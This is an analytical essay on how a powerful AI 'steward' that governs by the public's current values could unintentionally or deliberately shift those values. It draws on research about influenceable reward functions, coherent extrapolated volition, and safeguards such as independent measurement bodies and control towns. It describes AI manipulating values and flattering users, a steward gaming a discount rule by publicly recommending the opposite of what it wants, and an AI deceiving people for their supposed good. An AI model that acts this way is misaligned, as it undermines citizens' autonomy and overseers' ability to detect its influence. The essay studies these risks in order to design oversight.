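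The people interviewed may be unable to report the influence. Participants' opinions of the AI they talked to did not predict how much their values shifted, and most people who wrote with the biased autocomplete did not notice the bias.

How serious this is depends on how long the shift lasts. If it fades within minutes, the authority has mismeasured values that have not really changed. It can ask again later, though by then it may have acted on the first answer. If the shift lasts, asking again will give the same answer, which will now be accurate because people's values have changed to match it.

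## A superintelligent steward that reads public values and shapes them

The steward's charter requires it to follow the public's current values, so it has to keep measuring them while it governs and teaches the people who hold them. Even if it measures honestly and almost perfectly, the public could end up with very different values that nobody intended.

### How a two-point error becomes a fifty-point change

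Suppose 30% of citizens support a policy, such as letting the steward read private messages to prevent crime. Every year the steward publishes an estimate of support that is 2 percentage points too high. Citizens treat the estimate as a guide to what sensible people think, and actual support moves halfway towards it:

new support = 0.30 + ½ × (0.32 − 0.30) = 0.31

The next year the steward reports 33%, and support rises to 32%. Support keeps rising by one point a year and reaches 80% after 50 years, although no estimate was ever off by more than 2 points. A survey taken after each publication would make the steward look even more accurate, because support would already have moved halfway to the reported figure.

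The drift is this large because the errors are all in the same direction. If each estimate were equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low, the errors would mostly cancel, and support would typically move by only about 7 points in 50 years. An auditor with an ordinary survey, accurate to within 3 points, would find nothing wrong in any one year but could eventually notice that the errors were always in the same direction.

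Correcting the estimates would then stop the drift without reversing it. The public moves halfway toward each estimate, so an exactly correct estimate leaves support unchanged, whatever its level. Accurate estimates would keep support at 80% just as they would have kept it at 30%.

The outcome is different if something independent of the steward pulls people back. Suppose that the everyday experience of being watched undoes 5% of the gap between current support and the original 30% each year. Support then rises only until this loss equals the yearly gain of one point:

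0.05 × (support − 0.30) = 0.01

This happens at 50%. With a pull of 2% support would settle at 80%, and with a pull of 10% at 40%. In general, the public ends up displaced by

error × share of the error that people adopt ÷ pull

so doubling the pull does as much good as halving the error. Most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation with an AI fades within months, which suggests that a pull of this kind exists. But a steward that teaches children and supplies the news could weaken it without meaning to.

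Tomašev and colleagues derived a related result from their model of personal assistants that pull people towards outdated estimates of their values. If circumstances change at a steady rate and the other settings stay at their defaults, the equations give the following results.

| Strength of the assistant's pull | How far the person lags behind circumstances | Error in the assistant's estimate |
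|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

A strong pull from the assistant holds back both the user and the assistant's estimate of the user, so the gap between them stays the same. Checking only how well the assistants knew their users would not distinguish an assistant with no influence from one that had made its user's lag five times as long.

The lag gets worse if institutions follow the public, as they would under a living reading of a charter. People then adapt to institutions that change only after people do, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. If institutions adjust to the public as fast as people adjust to circumstances, society changes at half the pace it otherwise would, even when the assistants exert no pull. The pace falls to a third of what it otherwise would be with a pull of 0.1, and to a sixth with a pull of 0.4.

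### What superintelligence changes

Central banks and courts have only a rough idea of how people will respond to them. A superintelligent steward might predict the response to each announcement before making it. That could help it avoid distorting its own readings, and it might notice a persistent two-point error long before any auditor did. It could also use these predictions to steer people, by choosing announcements for their effect. Because it could plan over decades, it might find it worthwhile to change people in ways whose benefits take decades to appear.

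The steward also reaches everyone, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. It could simulate one, perhaps very well, but citizens who suspected it of changing their values would have to rely on the steward itself for the evidence.

Even perfect inference cannot settle which values ought to count. If two quite different kinds of schooling would each produce adults who were glad they had received it, a perfect forecast of both results would not determine which to choose.

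Someone could also exploit the instruction to follow current values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) warns that if people or AI systems can move an AI's target with money or rhetoric, they can hijack the AI even when nothing has gone wrong inside it. The public's current values can be moved this way, and the steward is better placed than anyone to do it.

### A formal model of changing values

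The usual mathematical model of an AI that acts over time is a Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another;
- a reward function, which gives each step a score.

The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Since the reward function never changes, the model cannot represent a person who changes her mind.

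In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extended the standard Markov decision process to the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. The new model adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes anything that affects their judgment, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The model describes one person, but Carroll and colleagues think it could easily cover a society whose collective preferences change.

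Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it then leaves him alone, he goes back to disliking them. The two versions of Bob score each step as follows.

| | By Bob's original values | By his values as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves him alone | 10 | −100 |
| AI shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

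No policy is best by both sets of values, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous. To say what the AI should do, someone has to decide which of Bob's values to score by. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 by his original values. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −300 by those values and 300 by the values he ends up with. Scoring each step by the values he holds at that moment gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is also higher than the score for leaving him alone.

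Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have in such a situation. In the table, Bob starts with his original values and, except under the myopic objective, the AI plans at least three steps ahead.

| Objective | What counts | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current values | Each step, by the values he holds then | Converts him | It pays to make people easier to please |
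| Final values | Every step, by the values he ends with | Converts him | Any influence is fine if he approves afterwards |
| Initial values | Every step, by the values he began with | Leaves him alone | It can lock in early values |
| Natural shifts | Each step, by the values he would have held without the AI | Leaves him alone | It gives up on helping people's values improve |
| Constrained | Current values, but the AI may not alter how they would naturally develop | Leaves him alone | It blocks most useful action |
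| Myopic | Only the next step, by current values | Leaves him alone | It plans badly and still allows quick tricks |
| Privileged | Every step, by one chosen set of values | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self must do at least as well as under inaction | Leaves him alone | It often permits nothing |

Carroll and colleagues proved that the objective based on current values rewards influence on those values in a fairly broad class of cases, even though it looks harmless. A charter that tells a steward to follow the public's current values comes close to this objective. Suppose an AI with this objective can change a person's values once, irreversibly, and the long-run average score would be higher afterwards than it could ever be without the change. The AI will make the change if it plans far enough ahead. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks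 over time have roughly this objective. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers are closer to the objective based on final values, which may help explain why they flatter users.

An AI that ignores every change in a person's values can still have an incentive to influence them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he won't try on his own and would hate it if he became one. An AI that judges by his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now scores every step at −10. An AI that judges by natural shifts, meaning the values he would have had without its influence, does the same, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

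A myopic AI, which looks only one step ahead, has its own problem. It serves clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust in the website later.

ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability), which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, is the most cautious of the eight about harm to any version of a person. In Bob's case it allows only inaction, but it is not always so restrictive. In another example, a man drinks less water than he would like, and an AI can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. All of his possible selves would rate the result at least as highly as inaction, so under ParetoUD the AI makes him anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

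Defending current values by saying that conversion must make Bob better off overall, because 100 is more than 30, assumes that different selves score outcomes on the same scale and that their scores can be added up. If the original Bob knew that his −100 would lose the vote, he could report −1,000, and the converted Bob could then raise his own figure. It isn't clear that careful measurement could stop this contest, since neither self has to be lying about which outcome he prefers.

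The paper's strongest result for a steward comes from a second story with the same scores and probabilities as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents when tired but is glad of once she has energy. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. But any objective that depends only on the scores and probabilities must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong. Even with all the information in the model, including how each person will respond, the AI still needs a judgment about which changes are legitimate. That judgment requires a baseline, the version of people's values against which to judge the AI's actions.

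### Freezing values

The simplest baseline is what the public valued on the day the charter took effect. In the privacy example, the steward would keep treating support as 30% no matter how much opinion changed, so its own estimates could no longer change the standard it had to meet.

Freezing the values would also prevent the steward from following a moral improvement. A steward that had taken the common values of 1800 as its standard would still be keeping women from voting. It might even undo such improvements. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later recovers by chance, an AI that judges by his initial values will convert him back. Updating the frozen values every few years may not help, because people whose values the AI has held in place will probably say they want to stay as they are.

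A fixed charter can also make people more alike. Tomašev and colleagues modelled two groups with opposite needs whose assistants all gave some weight to one set of values written by the developer. Both groups moved towards that set even when they had no contact with each other.

Defenders of freezing can reply that change is sometimes for the worse. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their model can't distinguish healthy adaptation from, say, an erosion of human rights, and that ties to older values might protect people from such erosion. This is a good reason to freeze some things, but not everything. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should be aligned to, proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, since almost any goal depends on them, and leaves the rest to pluralism. This floor would stop the steward from lying about how many people support surveillance,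 but if the public came to accept surveillance anyway, it wouldn't determine whether that acceptance should count.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

A steward could instead follow what people would want if they understood more. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, since he would have asked for box B had he known.

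Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, proposed that a superintelligence should act on humankind's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". It also assumes that people have become more like who they wish they were, and have developed together instead of in isolation. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes to be free of hatred, his extrapolated volition does not include the killing.

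He described three ways in which an extrapolation can be weak. It has spread when it could come out many different ways. It is muddled when the person would be unhappy with any answer. It is distant when the person today would need a long education to understand the answer, or couldn't understand it at all. The AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, though a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. The AI should also need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes but not forcing everyone to eat them.

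CEV could correct for some of the steward's influence. Citizens who came to accept surveillance because of inflated estimates might reject it on learning how that happened, and CEV would count the rejection. But the result depends on whose volition is extrapolated. If the steward starts with citizens educated in its own schools, some of its influence may survive any amount of reflection. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, refers to humans who exist at present. A steward that extrapolated only from people alive before it took power would avoid much of this loop, but it would ignore everyone born since.

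Critics doubt that human wishes would converge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that people build their ethics on a shared human core. If so, extrapolating people's wishes may not reveal any that they share. CEV's defenders can answer that it requires the AI to act only where wishes converge. Arbital suggests that nearly everybody might agree on not being turned into paperclips. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's future depends on choices people haven't yet made. This answer works better for an AI that intervenes rarely than for one that governs. For example, a steward that runs the postal service has to either read private letters or leave them unread, and citizens will live with the result while the question is still unsettled.

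A steward's citizens also cannot check the extrapolation. Yudkowsky would not trust a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested, because people are bad at predicting this and too fond of interfering in other people's lives. He thought different precautions applied to a superintelligence, which could predict Fred far better. *Position* replies that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would endorse a benevolent deception. Carroll and colleagues add that nobody can reach the idealised state in which people would give the right answers, so they treat CEV as an example of the privileged objective, where somebody has to choose the values.

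Yudkowsky's best protections against these dangers are the high standard for positive action and his rule that the AI should stop safely if human wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate. They make CEV more convincing as a veto on a steward's actions than as a plan for how it should govern.

### The values people would have had anyway

A counterfactual baseline is what the public would value if the steward had not influenced it. In the privacy example, support would have stayed at 30%, so the whole rise to 80% counts as the steward's doing. Unlike a frozen baseline, this one moves when values change for other reasons, such as a scandal at a private company that turns people against surveillance.

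The absence of a steward is hard to define, though. We can imagine switching off a personal assistant, but if the steward runs the schools and the police, its absence might mean the previous government, a rival AI or chaos, and each would produce different values.

Values that develop without the steward can also be harmful. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, concede that a baseline of no intervention fails where people's existing values encode harm, such as discrimination, addiction and violence. They suggest choosing a comparison that suits the setting, so one might compare an AI teacher with a good human tutor instead of with no teacher. This is sensible, but choosing the tutor means deciding in advance what good influence looks like.

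The counterfactual is therefore probably more useful for measuring how much a steward has changed people than for judging whether the change was good. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence calls for even more care when inaction is especially hard to define, as it is here.

### Agreement between earlier and later selves

Perhaps a change in values should count only if people would approve of it both before and after. Bob's conversion fails this test because his original self objects. A change that people drifted into and would once have rejected also fails, however content they are now. ParetoUD is a very strict version of the test because it considers every self a person could become, while a looser version considers only the selves at the beginning and the end.

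Even the looser version lets a person's existing prejudices rule out a change in their values. A man might grow up believing that wives should obey their husbands and give up this belief after years of marriage and argument. His later self would be glad of the change, but his earlier self would have been appalled. A test that required both to approve would put this change in the same category as Bob's conversion.

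One possible solution is to ask the earlier self about the process instead of the result. The same man might have agreed at the outset that honest argument and experience could change his mind, while refusing to let anyone change it with drugs or lies. This is promising, but people can't always judge a process in advance. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people in ways they could not have understood beforehand.

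They also cite Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who would replace the veto with a weighted combination of the values of past, present and future selves. In Bob's case the result then depends on the weights. If his two selves count equally, three steps of conspiracy theories score higher than three steps of being left alone, because the converted Bob feels so strongly. Leaving him alone scores higher only if his original self has at least about 65% of the weight. If the converted Bob felt twice as strongly, the original self would need 78%. A steward could therefore bias the total in its favour by turning people into enthusiasts.

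### Governing how values change

Two proposals from 2026 concentrate on the way values change instead of on a single correct set of them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims at human flourishing throughout the development and use of AI and does not assume that flourishing has one coherent endpoint. Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as a problem of control. People's preferences exist in layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and AI will inevitably affect how they develop. The AI should try to improve people's well-being, but only by means that satisfy five constraints:

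- Inner coherence limits how far the AI may set a person's layers of preference against one another, for example by encouraging her to earn more for her family through work that keeps her away from them.
- Reflective endorsement requires that she should not seriously regret the path when she looks back from the end of it.
- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences may depart from a baseline path.
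- Epistemic integrity forbids the AI to worsen factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the AI to preserve her options when it is unsure what she wants.

Reflective endorsement would not have protected the citizens in the privacy example, because 80% of them support the policy by the end. Bounded influence would have, if the steward measured it properly. Kanwal and Tran compare people's preferences at each moment with what they would have been by then on the baseline path. Support would be 5 points above that path after five years, so a limit of 5 points would stop the drift there. But if the steward measured only the change since last year, it would find a one-point change every year and never reach the limit. Under a charter that allows gradual change in values and compares each step only with the one before, the steward would miss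 the drift.

Epistemic integrity may also distinguish Bob from Diana, which their identical scores could not do. The AI changes Bob by making him believe falsehoods, whereas it can encourage Diana to exercise without misleading her. The constraint depends on what they believe, which the scores leave out.

An obvious objection is that the proposal still requires someone to make the difficult choices, including the baseline, the size of each limit and the method for measuring preferences that nobody can observe directly. Kanwal and Tran accept this and say their five constraints are only one possible set. They reply that every AI that influences people already embodies such choices, usually hidden in its design, and that writing them down lets people examine them. They also argue that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, which would place a steward under the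 strictest requirements.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which an assistant weakens its pull on a user's values when they have fallen behind what circumstances require. In their simulation, people recover faster from a sudden change if the assistant also updates its estimate of their values more quickly. If the estimate stays out of date, the assistant later pulls them partway back. But the assistant needs to know which values the circumstances require, and the simulation gives it that information. A steward would have to work this out, and its conclusion might depend a good deal on its own earlier influence.

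### When a change of values is moral learning

Suppose instead that the policy is a ban on factory farming. Support again rises from 30% to 80% over 50 years, but this time because the steward publishes accurate research on how much farm animals suffer. Under a frozen baseline, the steward would have to ignore both this change and the one over surveillance. Under a counterfactual baseline, both would count as the steward's effect. The public would endorse both afterwards. Yet many people would call the change over farming moral learning and the change over surveillance a mistake.

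People changed their minds for different reasons in the two cases. They came to oppose factory farming because of facts about animals, and those facts would still be reasons to oppose it if they learned exactly how the steward had presented them. Support for surveillance grew because people overestimated how many of their fellow citizens supported it, and many might withdraw their support on discovering the error. This suggests asking whether people would keep their new view after a full explanation of what caused it.

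The test is useful but not decisive, because a steward that never lies still chooses which truths to teach. It could publish everything known about animal suffering and very little about the farmers who would lose their livelihoods. People might endorse the result even after learning about the selection, because the steward had also taught them which considerations matter most. A steward that withholds a good argument to avoid influencing anyone isn't neutral either, since it helps preserve whatever people already believe.

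Too little influence still seems safer than too much in one respect, because the public is more likely to notice the mistake. If the steward wrongly holds back, citizens can still find the argument for themselves and some will complain that it was slow, whereas people it has wrongly persuaded will say it was right. But holding back also does harm, which in the farming case would fall on the animals until the public reached the same conclusion unaided.

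## Ways to separate the reading of values from the reader's influence

A steward that tries to hold back still has to read what the public values, and its reading will partly reflect its own past influence. The people who write its charter could limit how it reads those values, measure how much it has influenced people, or give the final decision to someone else.

### A reading rule fixed in advance

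A charter could specify exactly how the steward must measure public opinion. For example, it might allow the steward to read private messages only if at least 60% of adults approve in three yearly surveys in a row. The charter would also set the sample size and the wording of the question.

Commitment restricts the second step of the loop, where the measurer takes a reading. The steward can no longer look at the evidence and then pick the count that suits it. The US Supreme Court had that freedom in Atkins, where it could choose which states to count. Commitment can also improve the evidence, as it did for the central bank in Morris and Shin's model. They reached similar conclusions when the bank also wanted to influence traders' bets, which is closer to the steward's position.

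A fixed rule excludes evidence that its drafters didn't foresee. A question about "private messages" may make little sense in forty years, and whoever updates the wording regains some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove. Campaigners can also tailor their efforts to a published rule. Mississippi's legislators wrote the Supreme Court's phrase about standards of decency into their law, and people who wanted more surveillance would soon build their campaigns around the wording of the charter's question.

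The rule's main weakness is that it does nothing about the steward's effect on the public. If support for surveillance has drifted from 30% to 80%, a steward that follows the rule exactly will read 80%.

### A separate body that measures opinion

The charter could instead assign the measuring to somebody else. Many countries already do this with official statistics, because a government has an interest in its own unemployment figures. Britain's Statistics Authority, created by a 2007 law, answers to Parliament rather than ministers. The national statistics office announces its publication dates in advance, so nobody can delay bad news until a quiet week. In 2017 it also stopped giving ministers an early look at its figures.

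A similar body for public values would need its own budget and interviewers. It would also need to choose its own questions and publish its results to the steward and the public at the same time. Like a fixed rule, it acts on the second step of the loop, but it can also slow the drift. Support for surveillance drifted so far because every estimate erred in the same direction. If citizens relied on the separate body's surveys instead, and those surveys erred equally often in each direction, most of the errors would cancel.

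The public would have to pay for a separate body to run a second set of surveys, which would probably be less accurate than the steward's own. These surveys would also influence the answers to some degree. Kanwal and Tran describe asking people for their preferences as an intervention in how those preferences form. They cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when told how many patients survived it than when told how many died, although the odds were identical. People's preferences can also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. The separate body could randomly vary the wording and order of its questions and publish how much the answers differed. If a small change in wording moves support for surveillance by 20 points, many citizens probably have no firm view for the steward to follow.

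Formal independence can also fail. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures, which he claimed without evidence were rigged. A steward might never need to dismiss anyone if the body's staff had gone to the steward's schools and used its software. Even a completely independent survey will accurately measure whatever values the steward has already produced.

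### Discounting evidence the steward may have affected

Another rule would give less weight to evidence about a question once the steward has taken a position on it. Justice Alito reasoned this way when he refused to treat legislatures' silence after the Court's remarks in Coker as a sign of their values. The rule applies to the fourth step of the loop, where the measurer reads a fact that it may have helped change.

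Suppose 30% of citizens supported surveillance before the steward recommended it, and 50% do five years later. The steward could then calculate

reading = 30% + weight × (50% − 30%)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary living reading of 50%, and a weight of 0 freezes the reading at 30%. The right weight is the share of the change that the steward did not cause. If half of the rise came from a crime wave that would have happened anyway, the weight should be ½ and the reading 40%. But the people who write a charter can't know that share in advance, and it will differ from one question to the next.

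Any fixed weight below 1 also discounts moral learning. With a weight of ¼, a rise in opposition to factory farming from 30% to 80% would count as a rise to only 42.5%, even if accurate research had changed people's minds. A steward that governs for decades will eventually comment on almost everything, and the discount would then apply to nearly all recent evidence.

The steward could exploit the rule too. If it liked the public's present view, it could comment just before opinion changed, and the discount would protect the old view. It could also influence people without stating a position, for example through what its schools leave out. So somebody other than the steward would have to decide when the discount begins.

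One refinement would discount only movement towards the steward's position, because people who moved away from it apparently did so despite the steward's influence. This seems sensible if the steward states its real views. But a less honest steward could recommend the opposite of what it wanted, quietly teach in favour of what it did want, and have the resulting movement counted in full.

### Groups left outside the steward's influence

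Measuring how much of a change the steward caused requires a comparison with people it hasn't influenced. A charter could require a lottery to choose some towns where the steward does not teach, advise or publish its estimates. Because the choice is random, those towns should on average resemble the others in everything else. If support for surveillance is 50% in the exposed towns and 34% in the unexposed ones, the steward's influence accounts for about 16 points.

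Leaving some towns unexposed to the forecast interrupts the third step of the loop, people's response, for a small part of the population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a performatively stable model to an echo chamber, because the data that come from using it never count against it. The unexposed towns supply data that the forecast did not influence, so those data can reveal errors in it.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (*An engine not a camera*, 2024) ran a small experiment of this kind to measure how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging the page. In 2017 the European Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and how much that favouring mattered depends on the size of this effect.

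The researchers built a browser extension that hid each search results page for about 40 milliseconds, then showed either the original or an altered version, chosen at random. The extension could swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes, but it never added anything. If someone repeated a search, they saw the same arrangement. The researchers ignored each person's first four days, when participants might have behaved differently because they knew about the study. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they collected 45,625 usable clicks from 85 people, almost all on Google.

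| Change to the page | Searches | Fall in clicks on the top result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap it with the second result | All Google searches | 44% |
| Swap it with the third result | All Google searches | More than 50% |
| Add shopping boxes | Those that normally show them | 23% |
| Add shopping boxes and swap with the second result | Those that normally show them | 53% |
| Add advertisements and shopping boxes, and swap with the second result | Those that normally show them | 66% |

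In the first row, the top result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%, although the result itself hadn't changed. Performative power depends on a firm's most influential possible action, so the effect of a single rearrangement gives only a minimum for it. Similarly, a steward that varied one announcement at random would learn only the minimum of its influence, because its schools and laws might have far more influence than the announcement.

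Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so a search engine that looked only at clicks would find support for almost any order it chose. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first position than other results did when they were moved there. The clicks therefore carried some information about what people wanted, and the random swaps made it possible to separate that information from the effect of position.

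The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, and the Bing results come from only about 600 searches. The study also measured clicks, which are very different from moral values. Still, it shows that outsiders can measure a powerful firm's influence without its cooperation, provided they can change what people see. Citizens who distrust a steward's account of its own influence would want someone to be able to do this.

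### Why spillovers weaken the method

The search experiment randomly assigned the order of results for each search, not for each person, so the same participant might see Google's order in the morning and a different order in the afternoon. This works only if the order on one search doesn't affect what the person does on the next, which is partly why the researchers kept the changes small. (An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the evidence in the Commission's case, ended after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.) The assumption is reasonable for clicks, but it would fail for values because a citizen whom the steward has persuaded will still be persuaded the next day.

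A steward would therefore have to leave some people entirely unexposed, but the steward's influence could still reach them through others. Citizens in an unexposed town talk to relatives elsewhere, read books by people the steward taught, and live under laws that exposed voters chose. Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation only between particular pairs of people in a network, but cooperation rose across the whole network.

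Suppose support for surveillance would be 30% without the steward, and its influence has raised support to 50% in the exposed towns. If part of that influence indirectly reaches the unexposed towns, the comparison gives the following results.

| Share of the influence that reaches unexposed towns | Support in unexposed towns | Apparent influence | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20 points | 20 points |
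| 30% | 36% | 14 points | 20 points |
| 60% | 42% | 8 points | 20 points |
| 90% | 48% | 2 points | 20 points |

The more the steward's influence spreads between the towns, the smaller the difference an experiment will find between them. Finding almost no difference could therefore mean that the steward has very little influence, or that it has influenced everybody.

Choosing larger and more isolated places would reduce the spillover. But a country has few isolated regions, so chance differences between them would matter more, and people in an isolated region may respond to the steward differently from people in a capital city. A more serious problem is that measuring the effect of schooling on adult values would require some children to grow up without the steward's schools, even though those schools might be much better than the alternative and the children can't consent.

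A more modest version would withhold one thing at a time. Every town would have the steward's doctors and mathematics lessons, but a random tenth would not hear its estimates of public opinion on surveillance, and a different tenth would not hear its advice on farming. This would probably have caught the drift in the surveillance example early, since the drift came from published estimates. Some citizens would still learn the figures from friends, and the design would be much less useful for detecting the combined effect of everything the steward does.

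### Reinterpretation and formal amendment

All these safeguards leave the steward to decide when the charter's words have changed meaning. Under formal amendment, the meaning stays the same until citizens vote to change the text, so the steward cannot act on its reading of their values alone. If the charter protects privacy, for example, the steward could not read private messages, whatever its survey results, until a majority voted to allow it.

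Amendment is slow, and nobody can hold a referendum on every doubtful word. A majority may also vote to take away minority rights that a good interpreter might have protected. A more basic problem for the steward is that it has been teaching the voters, so letting them decide does not remove its influence. Once 80% of citizens support surveillance, an amendment to permit it could pass by four to one, and the steward could then cite a popular vote as well as a survey.

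Some constitutions guard against temporary enthusiasm by requiring more than one vote. In Nevada, voters must approve at two general elections any citizens' proposal to amend the state constitution. In 2022 they approved a new voting system with about 53% in favour, and in 2024 they rejected it by a similar margin.

A second vote helps correct for the steward's influence only if that influence fades between the votes. Suppose 45% of voters would support an amendment without the steward's campaign, and the campaign raises this to 60% for the first vote. If the steward then says nothing more about the amendment, support in the second vote will fall back toward 45% only as far as the campaign's effect has faded.

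| Share of the remaining effect that fades each year | Support four years later | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | Passes |
| 5% | 57% | Passes |
| 30% | 49% | Fails |

The effect of a single conversation with an AI fades much faster than this, so if the vote is delayed by a few years, the effect of a short campaign might well be gone by then. But a steward that keeps teaching between the votes renews its influence each year, and support stays at 60%.

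A longer delay could even make things worse. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. If new voters replace 2% of the electorate each year, about a third of the voters after 20 years will have joined since the first vote, most of them from the steward's schools. The first vote may also affect the second. Psychologists have found that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak.

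A charter could combine the two methods. For example, it could let the steward reinterpret a clause in ways that reduce its own powers but require an amendment to extend them. If the steward gives up a power by mistake, citizens are likely to notice and can vote to restore it.

### What current AI charters require

AI companies already publish documents that resemble charters, though the assistants they cover don't govern anyone. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom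 America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the spec's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or "what future society should choose". A model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as already made. A steward under this rule could show citizens its estimate of what they would want if they knew more, but it couldn't simply act on it.

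OpenAI had already committed in an earlier version of the Spec not to let its models be used to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes, and Mowshowitz reports that these principles have not changed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale.

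The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should not influence people by means that bypass their reason, and should encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The guidance that comes closest to the problem of drift is that Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society.

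Rules like these would forbid a steward to change people's values by deceit, and would probably restrain one that followed them sincerely. They are much less likely to catch drift that nobody intends. The steward in the surveillance example made an honest error of 2 points a year, which it would have willingly disclosed, and no single announcement looked like manipulation. Similarly, the chatbots that Rahman and colleagues told to recommend nothing still briefly shifted people's priorities. Finding such effects requires comparing many people, which a model can't do by examining its own conduct in one conversation.

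The new Spec also contains a small living reading. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI added a default that its models should follow relevant social norms. If people's conversations with AI gradually change those norms, a model that follows them will partly be following its own influence. The effect may be slight for rules of politeness, but it would be much larger for a steward that took its idea of privacy from prevailing norms.

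### Whether every government does the same

One objection is that every government shapes its citizens' values, so a steward would be nothing new. Kanwal and Tran give many examples of institutions that do this on purpose. Aristotle thought moral education should train people's desires through habit. Democratic theorists expect public institutions to cultivate fairness and tolerance, and health authorities try to make people want to stop smoking. Feminist scholars have argued that it is wrong to take preferences at face value where inequality has formed them.

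The objection is right that shaping values is not wrong in itself, and that a steward couldn't avoid it anyway, but this doesn't make the steward's reading of those values reliable. A health ministry that spends twenty years persuading people not to smoke defends the campaign by pointing to lung cancer, not by citing people's dislike of smoking as independent proof that they had wanted the campaign all along. A steward that follows current values has to justify itself by the public's approval, so it matters much more whether the steward produced that approval.

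The steward also has far more influence than an ordinary government. An ordinary government competes for influence with parents, churches, newspapers and opposition parties, and its citizens can compare their country with others. When a government controls the schools, the press and the opinion polls, outsiders give little weight to its claims of popular support. The steward's position is closer to that government's than to an ordinary democracy's, even if its intentions are much better.

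### Whether separation would leave the steward out of date

The opposite objection is that strictly excluding its own influence would leave a steward with outdated opinions. This is a serious problem for the discounting rule, which can hold back moral learning much as a frozen baseline does. It is less serious when the steward relies on unexposed groups, because their views still change with events and arguments from other sources. A separate measuring body needn't cause any delay.

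The tolerable delay depends on the decision. An ordinary survey is good enough for setting library opening hours, because if the steward misreads what people want, they will complain and it can change the hours next month. But if the steward has permission to read everyone's messages, people who know it is watching may stop objecting. For powers like that, a charter could reasonably require several safeguards at once, such as a separate survey, a comparison with towns that have not heard the steward's case, and two votes some years apart.

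Such a process might delay a good change by ten years or more, and the people it would have helped in the meantime would go without. The delay is probably justified for a power that could weaken citizens' ability to object, but probably not for a reform that would relieve suffering now and be easy to reverse.
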